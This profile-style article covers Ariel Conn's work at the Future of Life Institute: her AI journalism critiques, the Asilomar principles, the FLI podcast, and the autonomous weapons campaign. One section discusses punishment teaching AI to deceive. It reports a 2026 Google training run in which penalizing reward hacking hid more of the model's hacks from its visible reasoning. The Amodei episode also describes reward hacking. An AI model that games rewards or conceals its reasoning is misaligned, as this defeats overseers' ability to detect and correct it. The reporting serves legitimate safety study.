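# Ariel Conn's Work at the Future of Life Institute and on Autonomous Weapons

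## Conn's job at FLI and the effort to explain AI risk to the public

Ariel Conn is a science communicator who ran media and outreach for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and other technologies. She wrote articles for FLI's website, interviewed researchers, hosted its early podcast and worked on its campaign against lethal autonomous weapons. Since leaving FLI, she has focused on how people can stay responsible for what military AI does.

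In *Ariel Conn*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's site, Conn recounts taking a degree in English, working for a few years in advertising and marketing, and then returning to university for physics and geophysics. She studied earthquakes for a couple of years before combining her English and science training as a science communicator, and she came across FLI at about that time. *GC REAIM Expert*, a profile from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists bachelor's degrees in English and physics, a master's in geophysics, and work with NASA, MIT, Virginia Tech and two US national laboratories, but no training in AI. In the FLI profile, she advises newcomers to learn to communicate, because every science needs people who can build an "accurate and engaging narrative" around a technical subject.

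Conn's full title at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was Director of Communications/Outreach and Weapons Policy Advisor. According to FLI's biography of her, she held her media and outreach role from 2015 to 2019.

### A mild letter and its headlines

FLI's trouble with the press began in January 2015. About 70 researchers met for three days in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss AI safety, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months but told no journalists about it, so that people could talk freely without having their remarks attributed to them. Later that month it published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. The letter was optimistic and said little about risk beyond mentioning "potential pitfalls". CNET and BBC News nevertheless ran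 alarming headlines about it, and neither story quoted anyone who had helped to write it.

Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm this sort of fear and draw attention to more immediate problems, such as a mortgage lender's software digging too far into an applicant's data. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

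Popular Science oversimplified a little in blaming journalists. The research document that accompanied the letter had a section on superintelligence. Soon after the article appeared, Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants that FLI would administer, and spoke in a video about scenarios from which civilization might not recover. The magazine then added a note conceding that it had underplayed FLI's interest in the subject. FLI took the extreme scenarios seriously, and whoever ran its outreach would have to speak for it to a public that was already hearing mostly about those scenarios.

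Nothing in that account indicates that Conn attended the 2015 meeting. She attended FLI's next conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, and wrote the institute's page about it. FLI returned to Puerto Rico in January 2019 for a meeting on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do). A colleague of Conn's wrote the report on FLI's site, *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019), which described an attempt to look past near-term safety to the design of such systems. According to an FLI newsletter, Conn's podcast that month was about a survey of American attitudes to AI.

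### "When AI Journalism Goes Bad"

Conn (2016) criticized the press in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, published on April 26, 2016. It responded to two articles that the online magazine Slate had run the week before in its technology series, Future Tense.

The first was by Michael Chorost. In *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (Slate, 2016), he argued that to threaten people, a machine must want some state of the world, meet resistance, and want to overcome it. He held that wanting requires feeling, which software lacks. AlphaGo, the Google program that had recently beaten a world champion at the board game Go, took no pleasure in winning. Chorost thought machines could acquire feelings only through something like evolution, in an environment harsh enough to kill off most of them. But such machines would live among rewards and punishments, some of them from humans, and would develop moral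 intuitions as social animals have. Once they could also reason, they would have to justify themselves to others, which the philosopher Peter Singer believes gradually widens moral concern. Chorost concluded that by the time a machine could want to tile the Earth with solar panels, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, it would know that this was wrong.

Conn rejected the first step, arguing that a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything about it because the goal comes from its programming. Microsoft Office marks misspelled words without caring how anyone spells. Her better example is a robot that must reach a destination and puts arriving ahead of keeping to its path. If something blocks the way, the robot finds another route. On a small scale, it does what Chorost said required desire, which is to meet resistance and act to get around it. He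 could reply that dodging an obstacle is a long way from imagining and defeating human opposition, but that is an argument about the machine's abilities rather than its feelings. Conn's word "programmed" is too loose, though. AlphaGo's engineers trained it on millions of human games, as Chorost pointed out, and nobody wrote its way of winning into the code.

Conn's second reply was to Chorost's expectation that human penalties would push a machine toward morality. She answered that any child knows the best way to stay out of trouble is not to get caught. A superintelligent system could learn the same lesson, so punishment might "teach it to deceive us". People also cannot punish an act if they don't notice the harm it does.

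In 2016 this was conjecture, but in 2026 Google reported a case that bears on it. Developers now commonly train language models by scoring their answers and adjusting the models toward answers that score well. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces. Over the run, the frequency of hacking-related words fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves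 rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The resemblance to Conn's prediction is real. Punishment made the misbehavior harder to see and did not make it rarer. The system needed no human-like feelings for this to happen, and it did not pick up a moral sense along the way. (Chorost could fairly object that he was writing about machines that had evolved feelings, which nobody has built.)

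But this case is narrower than the one Conn imagined, in which an agent understands that it is being watched and decides to trick its overseers. Google's run was small and separate from any production model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. In a comparable run where the scoring process could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. So the concealment seems to have come from penalizing the visible reasoning in which the model disclosed its hacks, and penalties for bad conduct in general may not produce it. Google's figures can be explained without a decision to deceive, because training made the penalized wording less likely. They are therefore weak evidence of scheming, though the result may be much the same for someone trying to supervise the model.

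Conn had two further objections to Chorost. First, she argued that a superintelligent system need not resemble a human mind or have feelings, just as airplanes outfly every bird without sharing any of a bird's biochemistry. Second, Chorost had cited the long decline of human violence as grounds for hope, and Conn pointed out that even if machines followed the same course, people would first have to survive the machines' violent early stages. Chorost's article did not answer this second objection, which is probably her most damaging criticism of it.

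The second Slate article was by Adam Elkus, and Conn treated it more harshly. *How to Be Good* (Elkus, 2016), which also ran as *Why You Can't Teach Human Values to Artificial Intelligence*, criticized Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell had told *Quanta Magazine* that it might be possible to prove a machine had learned the basics of human values from watching how people behave. Elkus asked whose values those would be. He noted that psychologists had found that results from Western subjects often fail to hold elsewhere, and that Trump and Sanders supporters disagree within a single country. He also cited the sociologist Harry Collins, who had argued that communities rely on tacit knowledge that is hard to put into a computer. Elkus concluded that the harder problem was which people would have the power to make AI obey their values, and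 that no algorithm would solve it.

Conn granted that the premise was reasonable but objected that Elkus had built Russell's position out of snippets from one interview. Russell raised the same difficulty himself, she wrote, and had told a CERN audience that January that values differ between individuals and cultures. Elkus had also wondered whether a machine learning from films would take its view of race from *The Birth of a Nation*, the silent film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Conn replied that the machine could watch every film, read the reviews, and track how audiences' reactions changed over the decades.

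Conn's essay about misquotation misreports two writers itself. She attributes to Chorost the argument that a superintelligent mind would need time and resources before it could destroy anyone, but Chorost had credited that point to the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam before making an argument of his own. Her answer to it is also weak. Naam's point was that a machine would have to trade in the human economy to get what it needed, such as chip factories, and Conn says only that a smarter system could do this unnoticed in some way nobody can yet specify. Her error with Elkus is more serious. He had asked what gave Western, well-off, white male scientists such as Russell the right to *determine* how a machine develops human values. Conn reports him as saying that Russell has no right to work on the problem, which is a much sillier claim.

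Her main charge against Elkus still holds despite this. *Too smart for our own good?*, another reply hosted by FLI, also found that he had quoted Russell out of context and attacked a straw man, although it credited him with some good points.

Conn closed by arguing that articles like Elkus's hurt the whole field because they make a leading safety researcher look incompetent and raise public fear, which makes research harder to fund. She gave no evidence for the last step, and FLI's own history is some evidence against it, since Musk's $10 million arrived in the same week as the frightening headlines of 2015. The claim that a rebuttal seldom catches up with the original is better supported. Slate did publish an interview with Russell two days after Elkus's piece, which Conn acknowledged as a rare exception. But in March 2017 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted Chorost's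 line about rewards and punishments in *Scientific American* as a reason not to worry, eleven months after Conn had tried to refute that same sentence.

### The Asilomar principles

Answering bad articles one at a time is slow, and the 2017 conference gave FLI something of its own to publicize. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a five-day meeting that began with a two-day workshop for researchers who held FLI grants. People from AI, economics, law, ethics and philosophy then spent two and a half days debating the future of the technology. FLI posted recordings only of speakers who consented.

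The main product was the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements on how people should research, build and govern AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they were written. The organizers read existing reports on the risks and benefits of AI, compiled a long list of opinions about managing it, and condensed it into a draft by looking for overlap. Before the conference they surveyed the attendees and heavily revised the draft in response. At Asilomar, small groups went through the new draft, adding some principles and sometimes writing several competing versions of one. The organizers then polled all participants on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures by January 31.

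A threshold that high favors wording to which few people can object, and people who accept the same wording tend to still disagree about what it means. FLI's follow-up made many of these disagreements public. *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 15 interviews with researchers and 14 articles, each open to public comment. Conn's name is on at least five of the interviews. FLI's archive of her posts includes those with Joshua Greene, Susan Craw, John C. Havens and Susan Schneider, and she also signed the one with Patrick Lin. The overview of how the principles came about carries the byline "The FLI Team", so there is no basis for crediting her with drafting them. She did attend the conference, since Lin reminds her in their interview that "you and I spoke about this" there.

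In the interviews, Conn reads out a principle, the researcher reacts, and she sometimes presses further. The researchers were free to criticize the principles, and they did. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), Lin, a philosopher of technology, says he signed because FLI had consolidated the many existing lists of principles instead of inventing another. He then criticizes several of the principles. One asks for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Lin imagines a catastrophe that would affect everyone on Earth and has a probability of 0.000001%. Multiplying that by the 7.5 billion people then alive gives an expected toll of only about 75 deaths. If the count includes all the future generations who would never be born, the total can grow arbitrarily large, so that a very remote danger outweighs every ordinary one. The principle doesn't specify whether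 "commensurate" means in proportion to the probability, the damage or the product of the two, and Lin worries that the product may mislead.

Conn's follow-up questions contribute more to the interview with Schneider, a philosopher who works on machine minds. Schneider's first worry is governments and weapons. Conn suggests that commercial pressure to release a product first might be as dangerous. Schneider agrees and calls for regulators modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which vets medicines before sale. When Conn later asks how anyone would put the principles into practice, Schneider says she hasn't "the slightest idea". FLI published this uncomfortable answer about its own flagship document, which suggests that the series was more than promotion.

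The sharpest disagreement FLI printed was over the principle it named Capability Caution. The principle is that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported it by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He said safety researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and that no harm is done if they turn out to be wrong. Dan Weld of the University of Washington had also signed the principles, and he agreed with this one as written because he thought a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But he objected to the hint that superhuman AI was close and deserved worry now. He thought this distracted from problems likely to arrive sooner, including lost jobs and a terrorist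 using an AI system to kill people.

Yampolskiy's comment tends to support Weld's concern. The principle is only that nobody should assume a limit on AI's capabilities, but Yampolskiy assumes there is none, which is the inference Weld feared readers would make. Preparing for the worst also takes attention and money away from other problems unless both are unlimited, and Weld was denying that they are. Neither point shows that Weld had the priorities right. That depends on how soon very capable systems come and how long the preparation takes, and the principle doesn't cover either.

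Unlike both men, Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety and had been a guest at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, was outside the process, and he refused to sign the principles. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency...*, observed that they called for transparency only when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. He wanted developers to disclose what every advanced system is for and how it works. Otherwise, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the vaguer principles in good faith. A person might control their own data, as one principle provides, and still not know that someone was using it to shift their political opinions. Hibbard answered the objection that openness would help criminals by arguing that respectable firms also hide misconduct in secret software, as Volkswagen did with its emissions,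 and that governments could detect rogue AI projects by the computing power and data they consume.

Hibbard also complained about the guest list. In a 2016 article, he and co-authors including David Hanson, a robot maker, and Ben Goertzel, who chairs a conference series on artificial general intelligence, had called for this kind of transparency. FLI did not invite Hibbard, Hanson or Goertzel to Asilomar, where, Hibbard wrote, they could have argued for a stronger principle. With a 90% threshold and industry in the room, such a principle might well have failed anyway, but the 90% measures agreement only among people FLI had chosen to invite. FLI seems never to have answered Hibbard in public.

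## Making the FLI podcast

The Asilomar interviews appeared as text, but by then Conn had been recording audio interviews with researchers for more than a year. The oldest item in FLI's podcast feed is *Climate interview with Seth Baum* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), dated December 22. FLI's page doesn't name the interviewer, but Conn wrote in *Were the Paris Climate Talks a Success?* (2015) that she talked to Baum on December 18, six days after the talks ended. Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilization. He thought the Paris agreement was "probably about as good as we're going to get", because a formal treaty was unlikely to get the 67 votes it needed in the US Senate.

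The Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Interview with David Wright* (2016) followed on January 14. Wright worked on global security at the Union of Concerned Scientists. Conn again published an article alongside the recording, and *The Nuclear Weapons Threat and the Political Campaigns* (Conn, 2016) set out the case against keeping missiles on hair-trigger alert, ready to launch within minutes of a warning. A false alarm could start a war, and launching that quickly is unnecessary because submarines could still strike back after an enemy had destroyed the bombers and silos. She told readers they should listen to the interview, but they could follow the argument without it.

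Nothing more appeared in the feed for six months. Then the Future of Life Institute's *FLI July, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) announced that FLI was "considering a leap into podcasting" and offered a trial episode. In it, Conn and Baum tried to work out, with help from a Virginia Tech seismologist, whether an earthquake could threaten all of humanity, perhaps by releasing a biohazard or wrecking the world economy. The episode was modeled on *MythBusters*, a television show that tests popular beliefs, and *What If*, a series in which the cartoonist behind xkcd answers absurd science questions. FLI asked its readers whether the episode was entertaining enough to become a regular series.

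The podcast became more conventional. FLI later added a note to the page for *Earthquakes As Existential Risks?* (2016) saying that the episode "was just for fun". The next episode, in August, was a straightforward interview about AI safety. From then on FLI released at least one episode a month, and by January 2017 the podcast had covered nuclear winter, autonomous weapons and the past year's advances in AI.

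### What the format offered

Conn usually had two guests. She told listeners that *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (Future of Life Institute, 2018), for which she merged interviews with six people, was a departure from "our standard two-guest interview format". *Feeding Everyone in a Global Catastrophe with Dave Denkenberger & Joshua Pearce* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) is a typical late episode. The guests, both engineers, had written a book on how to feed people if smoke from a nuclear war, or dust from a volcano or an asteroid, blocked the sun. FLI published the recording with a list of topics, references and a full transcript.

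Conn's questions in that episode are simple, and several of them work well. Early on she asks the guests to define a catastrophe. Later she mentions that Hurricane Dorian has just struck the Bahamas, and asks whether their work could help people stranded there now. Denkenberger suggests fast-growing mushrooms and protein squeezed from leaves, which a charity already makes in poor countries. Conn also asks what would happen in the first weeks and months, which a specialist talking to other specialists might never have asked, and the answers reveal a large gap in the plan. Pearce says most of the alternative foods would take about a year to produce at scale, while stored food would last roughly six months. Denkenberger thinks it could last as little as two or three. Leaves might help to fill the gap, but Pearce says there has been hardly any research on whether people can safely eat concentrate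 made from ordinary tree leaves.

The same interview also includes a claim that Conn should have questioned harder. Pearce says he and Denkenberger calculated that a rational state could fire 100 nuclear weapons before the effects damaged its own society, even if nobody fired back. That number must depend heavily on what burns and how much smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, but Conn doesn't ask how they got it. References would help a listener find the study, but most people who hear a podcast in the car won't look for it.

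Conn often invited pairs of guests who already agreed. Denkenberger and Pearce had worked together for about 18 years. Alan Robock and Brian Toon, her guests on nuclear winter in 2016, had been collaborating for ten, according to the Future of Life Institute. CSER's *Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat* (2019) records that she spoke to two researchers from the same Cambridge centre for an episode on that subject. Such pairs can explain a shared position well, but they are unlikely to expose its weak points, and a generalist host could not supply that challenge herself.

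Conn had even less distance from her subject in the year-end episodes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017), she and her colleagues discussed FLI's own achievements. These episodes are a useful record of what FLI was proud of, but they are more like an annual report than an interview.

Covering several risks in one podcast suited FLI, which worked on all of them, and let listeners who came for climate change hear about AI too. However, listeners who cared only about AI had to skip many episodes. The audience's interests seem to have been fairly broad. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI December 2018 Newsletter* named an episode on autonomous weapons and an interview with the astronomer Martin Rees on humanity's prospects as the year's most popular. Kumar's (2020) *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* named an episode on the side effects of climate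 change and one on AI ethics as the most popular of 2019. Neither newsletter gave listener numbers, so the podcast's reach cannot be judged.

### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The August 2016 episode, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was the first episode about AI in the feed. Conn's guests were Baum and Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google to OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. The episode shared its title with a new paper on which Amodei was lead author.

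The transcript of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016) begins with Conn's reason for arranging the conversation. She had watched all four of that year's White House symposia on AI, where researchers repeatedly insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described work on control, transparency and bias, which would also matter for advanced AI. She wondered why people drew such a firm line between short-term and long-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn replied that overpopulation is already a problem, and suggested solving it now to avoid the trouble later. Her reply assumes that the present and future problems are the same, which her guests would have to show.

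Conn then handed over to Baum, who asked Amodei all the remaining questions. She came back only to thank them both. She deserves credit for the subject and the framing, but Baum did the interviewing.

Amodei's worries had started with ordinary failures, such as a speech recognizer that was trained on unaccented Americans in quiet rooms and did terribly with accents or background noise. He explained that developers train a system toward an "objective function", a measure of how well it is doing. He said the measure could be wrong, or right but impractical to check very often, or the system could do damage while it was still learning.

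He illustrated the paper's five problems with a cleaning robot. If it earns points only for moving a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way, which is a negative side effect. If its score depends on how little dirt it can see, it can close its eyes or shovel the mess into a closet, which is reward hacking, the fault Google was trying to penalize in its 2026 training run. Oversight is also a problem, because a robot that asks the owner before throwing away each object is safe but useless, while one that guesses may throw out a ticket to tomorrow's concert. A robot that experiments to learn may stick a wet mop into an electrical outlet, which is the problem of safe exploration. And if it learned its job on factory floors, it may use the same harsh chemicals in an office because it fails to cope with what researchers call distributional shift.

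Baum kept restating these points in familiar terms, such as the genie who grants a wish too literally. He pushed back once, saying it surely wouldn't be hard to train an AI to recognize trash. Amodei was "pretty optimistic" about that case, but he called the robot a parable meant to show that human preferences are often subtle and that a system can't keep stopping to ask about them.

Near the end, Baum returned to Conn's question about the short and long term. Amodei said the same problems in a system more powerful than humans would lead to some of the scenarios Nick Bostrom describes. Amodei's disagreement with people who study those scenarios was "more tactical". He wanted to work on faults he could test in existing systems, so experiments could show him where he was wrong. He added that Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, had praised the paper.

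This supports Conn's view, since it identifies particular faults that weak and powerful systems could share. But a remedy for a weak system might not work on a powerful one. You can stop a cleaning robot from hiding dirt by looking in the closet, but that may not work on a system that understands how you inspect it. Amodei only hoped that present work would "shed light on the longer-term issues", and Baum didn't ask why it might not. Nobody on the episode spoke for Ng's side. Baum could have asked Amodei, who had worked at Baidu, about the Mars remark. When Baum asked whether anyone was pushing back, Amodei said he had met nobody who thought that no one should work on such problems. But someone can accept that some people should work on them and still think that fears about superintelligence are premature.

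A lay listener would get a good idea of how an AI system can cause harm without malice, but would learn very little about how to prevent it. Amodei mentions that the paper suggests some remedies, but he hardly describes them. The episode page, the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016), has a glossary for beginners. It distinguishes conventional software from systems that learn, a distinction Conn had blurred in her essay that April. Its example of reward hacking is poor, though, because a cleaning robot that throws away all the mess it sees is doing more or less what it should. The transcript could also mislead anyone quoting it, because it runs Amodei's explanation of reward hacking together with Baum's question, under Baum's name.

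Amodei appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, the following July. The show notes for that episode, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), linked to the FLI episode as a "detailed interview about this paper".

### A second series, and "Not Cool"

In February 2018, Conn interviewed her colleagues Lucas Perry and Meia Chita-Tegmark about value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values (Kumar, 2018, *FLI February, 2018 Newsletter*). Two months later, Perry began a separate series on the subject for listeners who wanted more technical detail. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI April 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists his first episode, with the researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell, on algorithms that learn what their users want. Conn's show that month was about nuclear close calls, including the recent false missile alert in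 Hawaii.

The two series ran side by side from then on. Perry's was narrower in subject but not always more technical. That October he talked to the philosopher Peter Singer about whether moral facts exist, while Conn's guests included two people discussing a new report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Conn also kept covering AI, and each January she reviewed the previous year's advances in the field with researchers.

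Conn's largest audio project began as a plan to talk to five or six scientists. In the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Epilogue* (2019), she says climate news had overwhelmed her that spring. The IPCC was calling for massive changes by 2030 to keep warming under 1.5 degrees Celsius, and each new study seemed worse than the last. She thought the conversations would give a better picture of the problem and of what people could realistically do. She planned to record in May, perhaps running into June, and release one episode a week for a few weeks over the summer.

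"Not Cool" started in September instead, with new episodes on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and featured 31 experts over 26 episodes. Kumar (2019), in *FLI September, 2019 Newsletter*, wrote that FLI made it because the news kept getting worse while the solutions, "at least as reported", remained vague. The early episodes covered misinformation, climate models, tipping points and geoengineering. Later ones were on carbon budgets, finance, deforestation and armed conflict, and two were about using machine learning against climate change. Robock and Toon both returned. Conn still listed subjects she had not reached, including feedback loops and animal agriculture, and said that every answer had raised more questions.

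Conn concluded that the situation is bad but solvable. She said that alternatives to most fossil fuel technologies already exist, although construction and flying remain hard, and that the political will to use them is missing. She planned to vote, move her money out of a credit union that supported fossil fuels, buy an electric bike, eat less meat and try to fly less for work. Only voting is a political act, so her plans don't match her diagnosis well. She partly recognized this, pointing out that she had wind power and curbside composting only because her utility and her town had decided to offer them.

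Conn had already given up the main show when the series ended. Her last monthly episode was the September 2019 one on feeding everyone. On October 31, in the Future of Life Institute's *Cosmological Koans* (2019), Perry told listeners that Conn was leaving her role and that he would take over. He said the main podcast would keep covering existential risk broadly, including climate change and biological threats, and that his alignment series would continue alongside it. Conn's last episode as host of any FLI series seems to be the "Not Cool" epilogue of November 27.

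The two remaining shows did not stay separate for long. On the Future of Life Institute's *Our content* page, the alignment series' name last appears in an episode title in April 2020, and titles from June onward have no series name. Perry's guests that year included alignment researchers and a writer on secular Buddhism. He was still the host when Amodei returned, this time with his sister Daniela, to talk about Anthropic.

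## Campaigning for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons

While she was making the podcast, Conn also worked on FLI's campaign against lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In a press release of July 18, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), she defined LAWS as weapons that can "identify, target, and kill a person" when nobody makes the final decision to use lethal force. She excluded the drones then in service, because people controlled them, and systems that only defend against other weapons, because "lethal" implies killing a human.

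Conn's definition allows equipment that many armed forces would refuse to give up, such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. But a state could argue that it also permits the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. The Harpy isn't defensive, and it would probably kill anyone standing next to the radar, but it looks for a radar signal, not a person. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, avoided this problem by opposing any system that selects and fires on targets without meaningful human control, whether or not the target is a person.

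Conn discussed the Harpy later that month in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). Her guests were Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons; Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney; Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that works on weapons law; Mary Wareham and Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch; and the philosopher Peter Asaro. Conn told Scharre that she personally supported a ban but thought the issue was "really complicated".

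### The case for a ban

Asaro made the moral argument that any killing a machine decides on is arbitrary. Killing is generally wrong, he said, and exceptions such as self-defense must be justified by reasons. A machine applies a rule when certain conditions hold, but it has no reasons in this sense. He also thought human dignity was a relation between people, so everyone loses some of it when a society lets machines kill, much as they do when it accepts torture.

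An obvious objection is that a missile has no reasons either, but the commander who fires it does. Asaro denied that programming a weapon in advance could supply the missing judgment. But a commander's reasons clearly apply to a missile strike on a tank they have seen, and apply much less if they don't know what the weapon will find. The moral argument therefore depends on the practical question of how much the commander knew.

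The legal argument starts from international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Walsh said existing algorithms were too stupid to do either. Docherty argued that weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes human judgment, which nobody can program. At a UN meeting that August, Human Rights Watch also invoked the Martens Clause, which requires states to respect "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that no specific law covers. Docherty told delegates that fully autonomous weapons would violate both.

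Autonomous weapons could also make war crimes easier to commit and harder to prosecute. A prosecutor usually has to prove intent, which would be difficult in a case Asaro imagined, where a commander sends out a system suspecting, and privately hoping, that it will devastate a village.

Better technology might answer some of these objections. Walsh acknowledged this, and said he would worry at first that the weapons were too incompetent to obey the law, and later that they were frighteningly competent. Poor image recognition is a good reason not to deploy a weapon now, but it can't justify a permanent ban by itself.

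FLI's main argument was that the weapons would spread. Unlike nuclear bombs, autonomous weapons don't need rare materials, so once a major power started making them, others could produce them cheaply and some would reach the black market. Walsh thought they would be easier for North Korea to get than nuclear weapons had been. He added that a victim might not know who had attacked, because a captured drone might not be traceable to its owner and there would be no radio signal to trace back to a base.

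### Why states disagree

Scharre was the guest most doubtful about a ban. Conn put him first and gave him about 37 minutes, which makes this episode more balanced than those in which her guests agreed.

Scharre explained how hard it is to turn "humans should decide" into a rule that an engineer can follow. A missile that searches for a tank for one minute within one kilometer is still under the control of the person who fired it, but one that searches for eight hours over 1,000 kilometers is a very different weapon. He compared the first to a police dog sent after a suspect and the second to a mad dog roaming the streets. He knew of no obvious place to draw the line between them, and the right limit for tanks in a city would be wrong for ships at sea.

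Moyes had tried to focus the debate with the phrase "meaningful human control", which he is credited with coining. He didn't think it was enough for a person to press a button whenever a screen prompted them. The law places duties on commanders for each attack, and if one "attack" can extend over a huge area for hours, nobody can really assess its effects. But states could accept the phrase without agreeing on what it required. Wareham said some counted good programming or a legal review of the weapon as control. Britain had defined autonomous weapons as systems able to understand a commander's intent, which Moyes said was close to science fiction. A ban based on that definition would affect almost nothing anyone was building.

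Even a clear rule can fail when armies distrust each other. Scharre had studied earlier bans and found that simple ones last better. In the Second World War the European powers held huge stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Restraint over bombing cities collapsed after a German crew strayed off course and hit London by mistake. Scharre said bans also do better when a weapon is more horrible than useful and when few countries have to agree.

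He was also skeptical of the campaign's methods. Great powers had driven most past bans, usually because they feared a military disadvantage. Campaigners had won treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, but those weapons were maiming people every day, while autonomous weapons were still mostly hypothetical. He didn't think berating the major military powers about humanitarian law was "a winning argument".

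Conn asked Docherty and Wareham for a case in which states had banned a weapon before it caused a disaster. Docherty named blinding lasers, which states outlawed in the 1990s under the same treaty they now use for talks on autonomous weapons. The example is a good answer to the claim that a ban needs victims, but a weaker one to Scharre's point about military value, since armies probably gave up much less with blinding lasers than they would with weapons that can keep fighting when the enemy jams their communications.

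States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. The CCW works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Wareham said the main obstacles in 2018 were Israel, Russia and the United States. They said it was too early to decide where the talks should lead. Docherty replied that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for waiting when the possible harm to the public is serious.

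### The open letter and "Slaughterbots"

FLI's campaign had begun before most of this diplomacy, with an open letter on July 28, 2015. Walsh, who helped publish the letter, wrote in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter was meant to prevent an arms race by showing governments that the people best able to build these weapons did not want to. The signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines could save lives on the side that owned the machines, but thought it would make wars easier to start.

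The philosopher Jai Galliott called the letter "misguided" and "reckless" and thought people should welcome lethal autonomous weapons. The Week noted that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had signed it, in an article with the fatalistic title *Why it's too late to prevent the robot apocalypse*. There is no sign that Conn helped draft the letter.

In November 2017 FLI released "Slaughterbots", a short fictional film in which tiny drones recognize a person, fly to the person's head and set off an explosive. Terrorists get hold of the drones and carry out mass killings. The film was meant to make the danger of cheap, widely available weapons vivid to people who would never read an open letter. It had over 2 million views by December 22, when Scharre attacked it in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He called it propaganda, and in the extract published by his think tank, CNAS (2017), he complained that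 its slick production helped to "gloss over its leaps of logic".

Mind Matters (2018) reproduces the four assumptions Scharre objected to: that governments would mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defense existed, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He judged them "questionable, at best", and some fanciful.

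Conn wrote the published reply with Stuart Russell, Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark. Scharre's rejoinder, excerpted by CNAS (2018), confirms that she was a co-author. The reply's central argument was that a few people could launch an enormous number of autonomous weapons because nobody has to supervise each one.

Scharre later told Breaking Defense (2019) that defenses included jamming, high-powered microwaves, nets, other drones and ordinary bullets, and he expected countermeasures to improve as the threat grew. One signatory of FLI's 2018 pledge thought that in most cases there would be "no practical defense". That is too strong, but Scharre's list is not very reassuring either, because jamming a drone's radio link won't stop one that needs no link, and nets only help where somebody has put them up. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops low-cost autonomous drones,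 seems to have the most sensible position of the three. He thought the threat was real and that defense was a hard research problem governments should fund immediately.

The argument over proliferation is about how many weapons terrorists could get. Scharre said that terrorists already had the basic technology and that nobody could keep it from them, so a treaty would not help. But he also thought governments could keep military-grade weapons from them. Both claims can be true if he meant that terrorists can build a few crude drones but can't get thousands of good ones. Russell answered in Breaking Defense that the real barrier is mass production. If so, a treaty could be useful because it would keep arms manufacturers from making the weapons in bulk, even though it would not stop amateurs from building their own.

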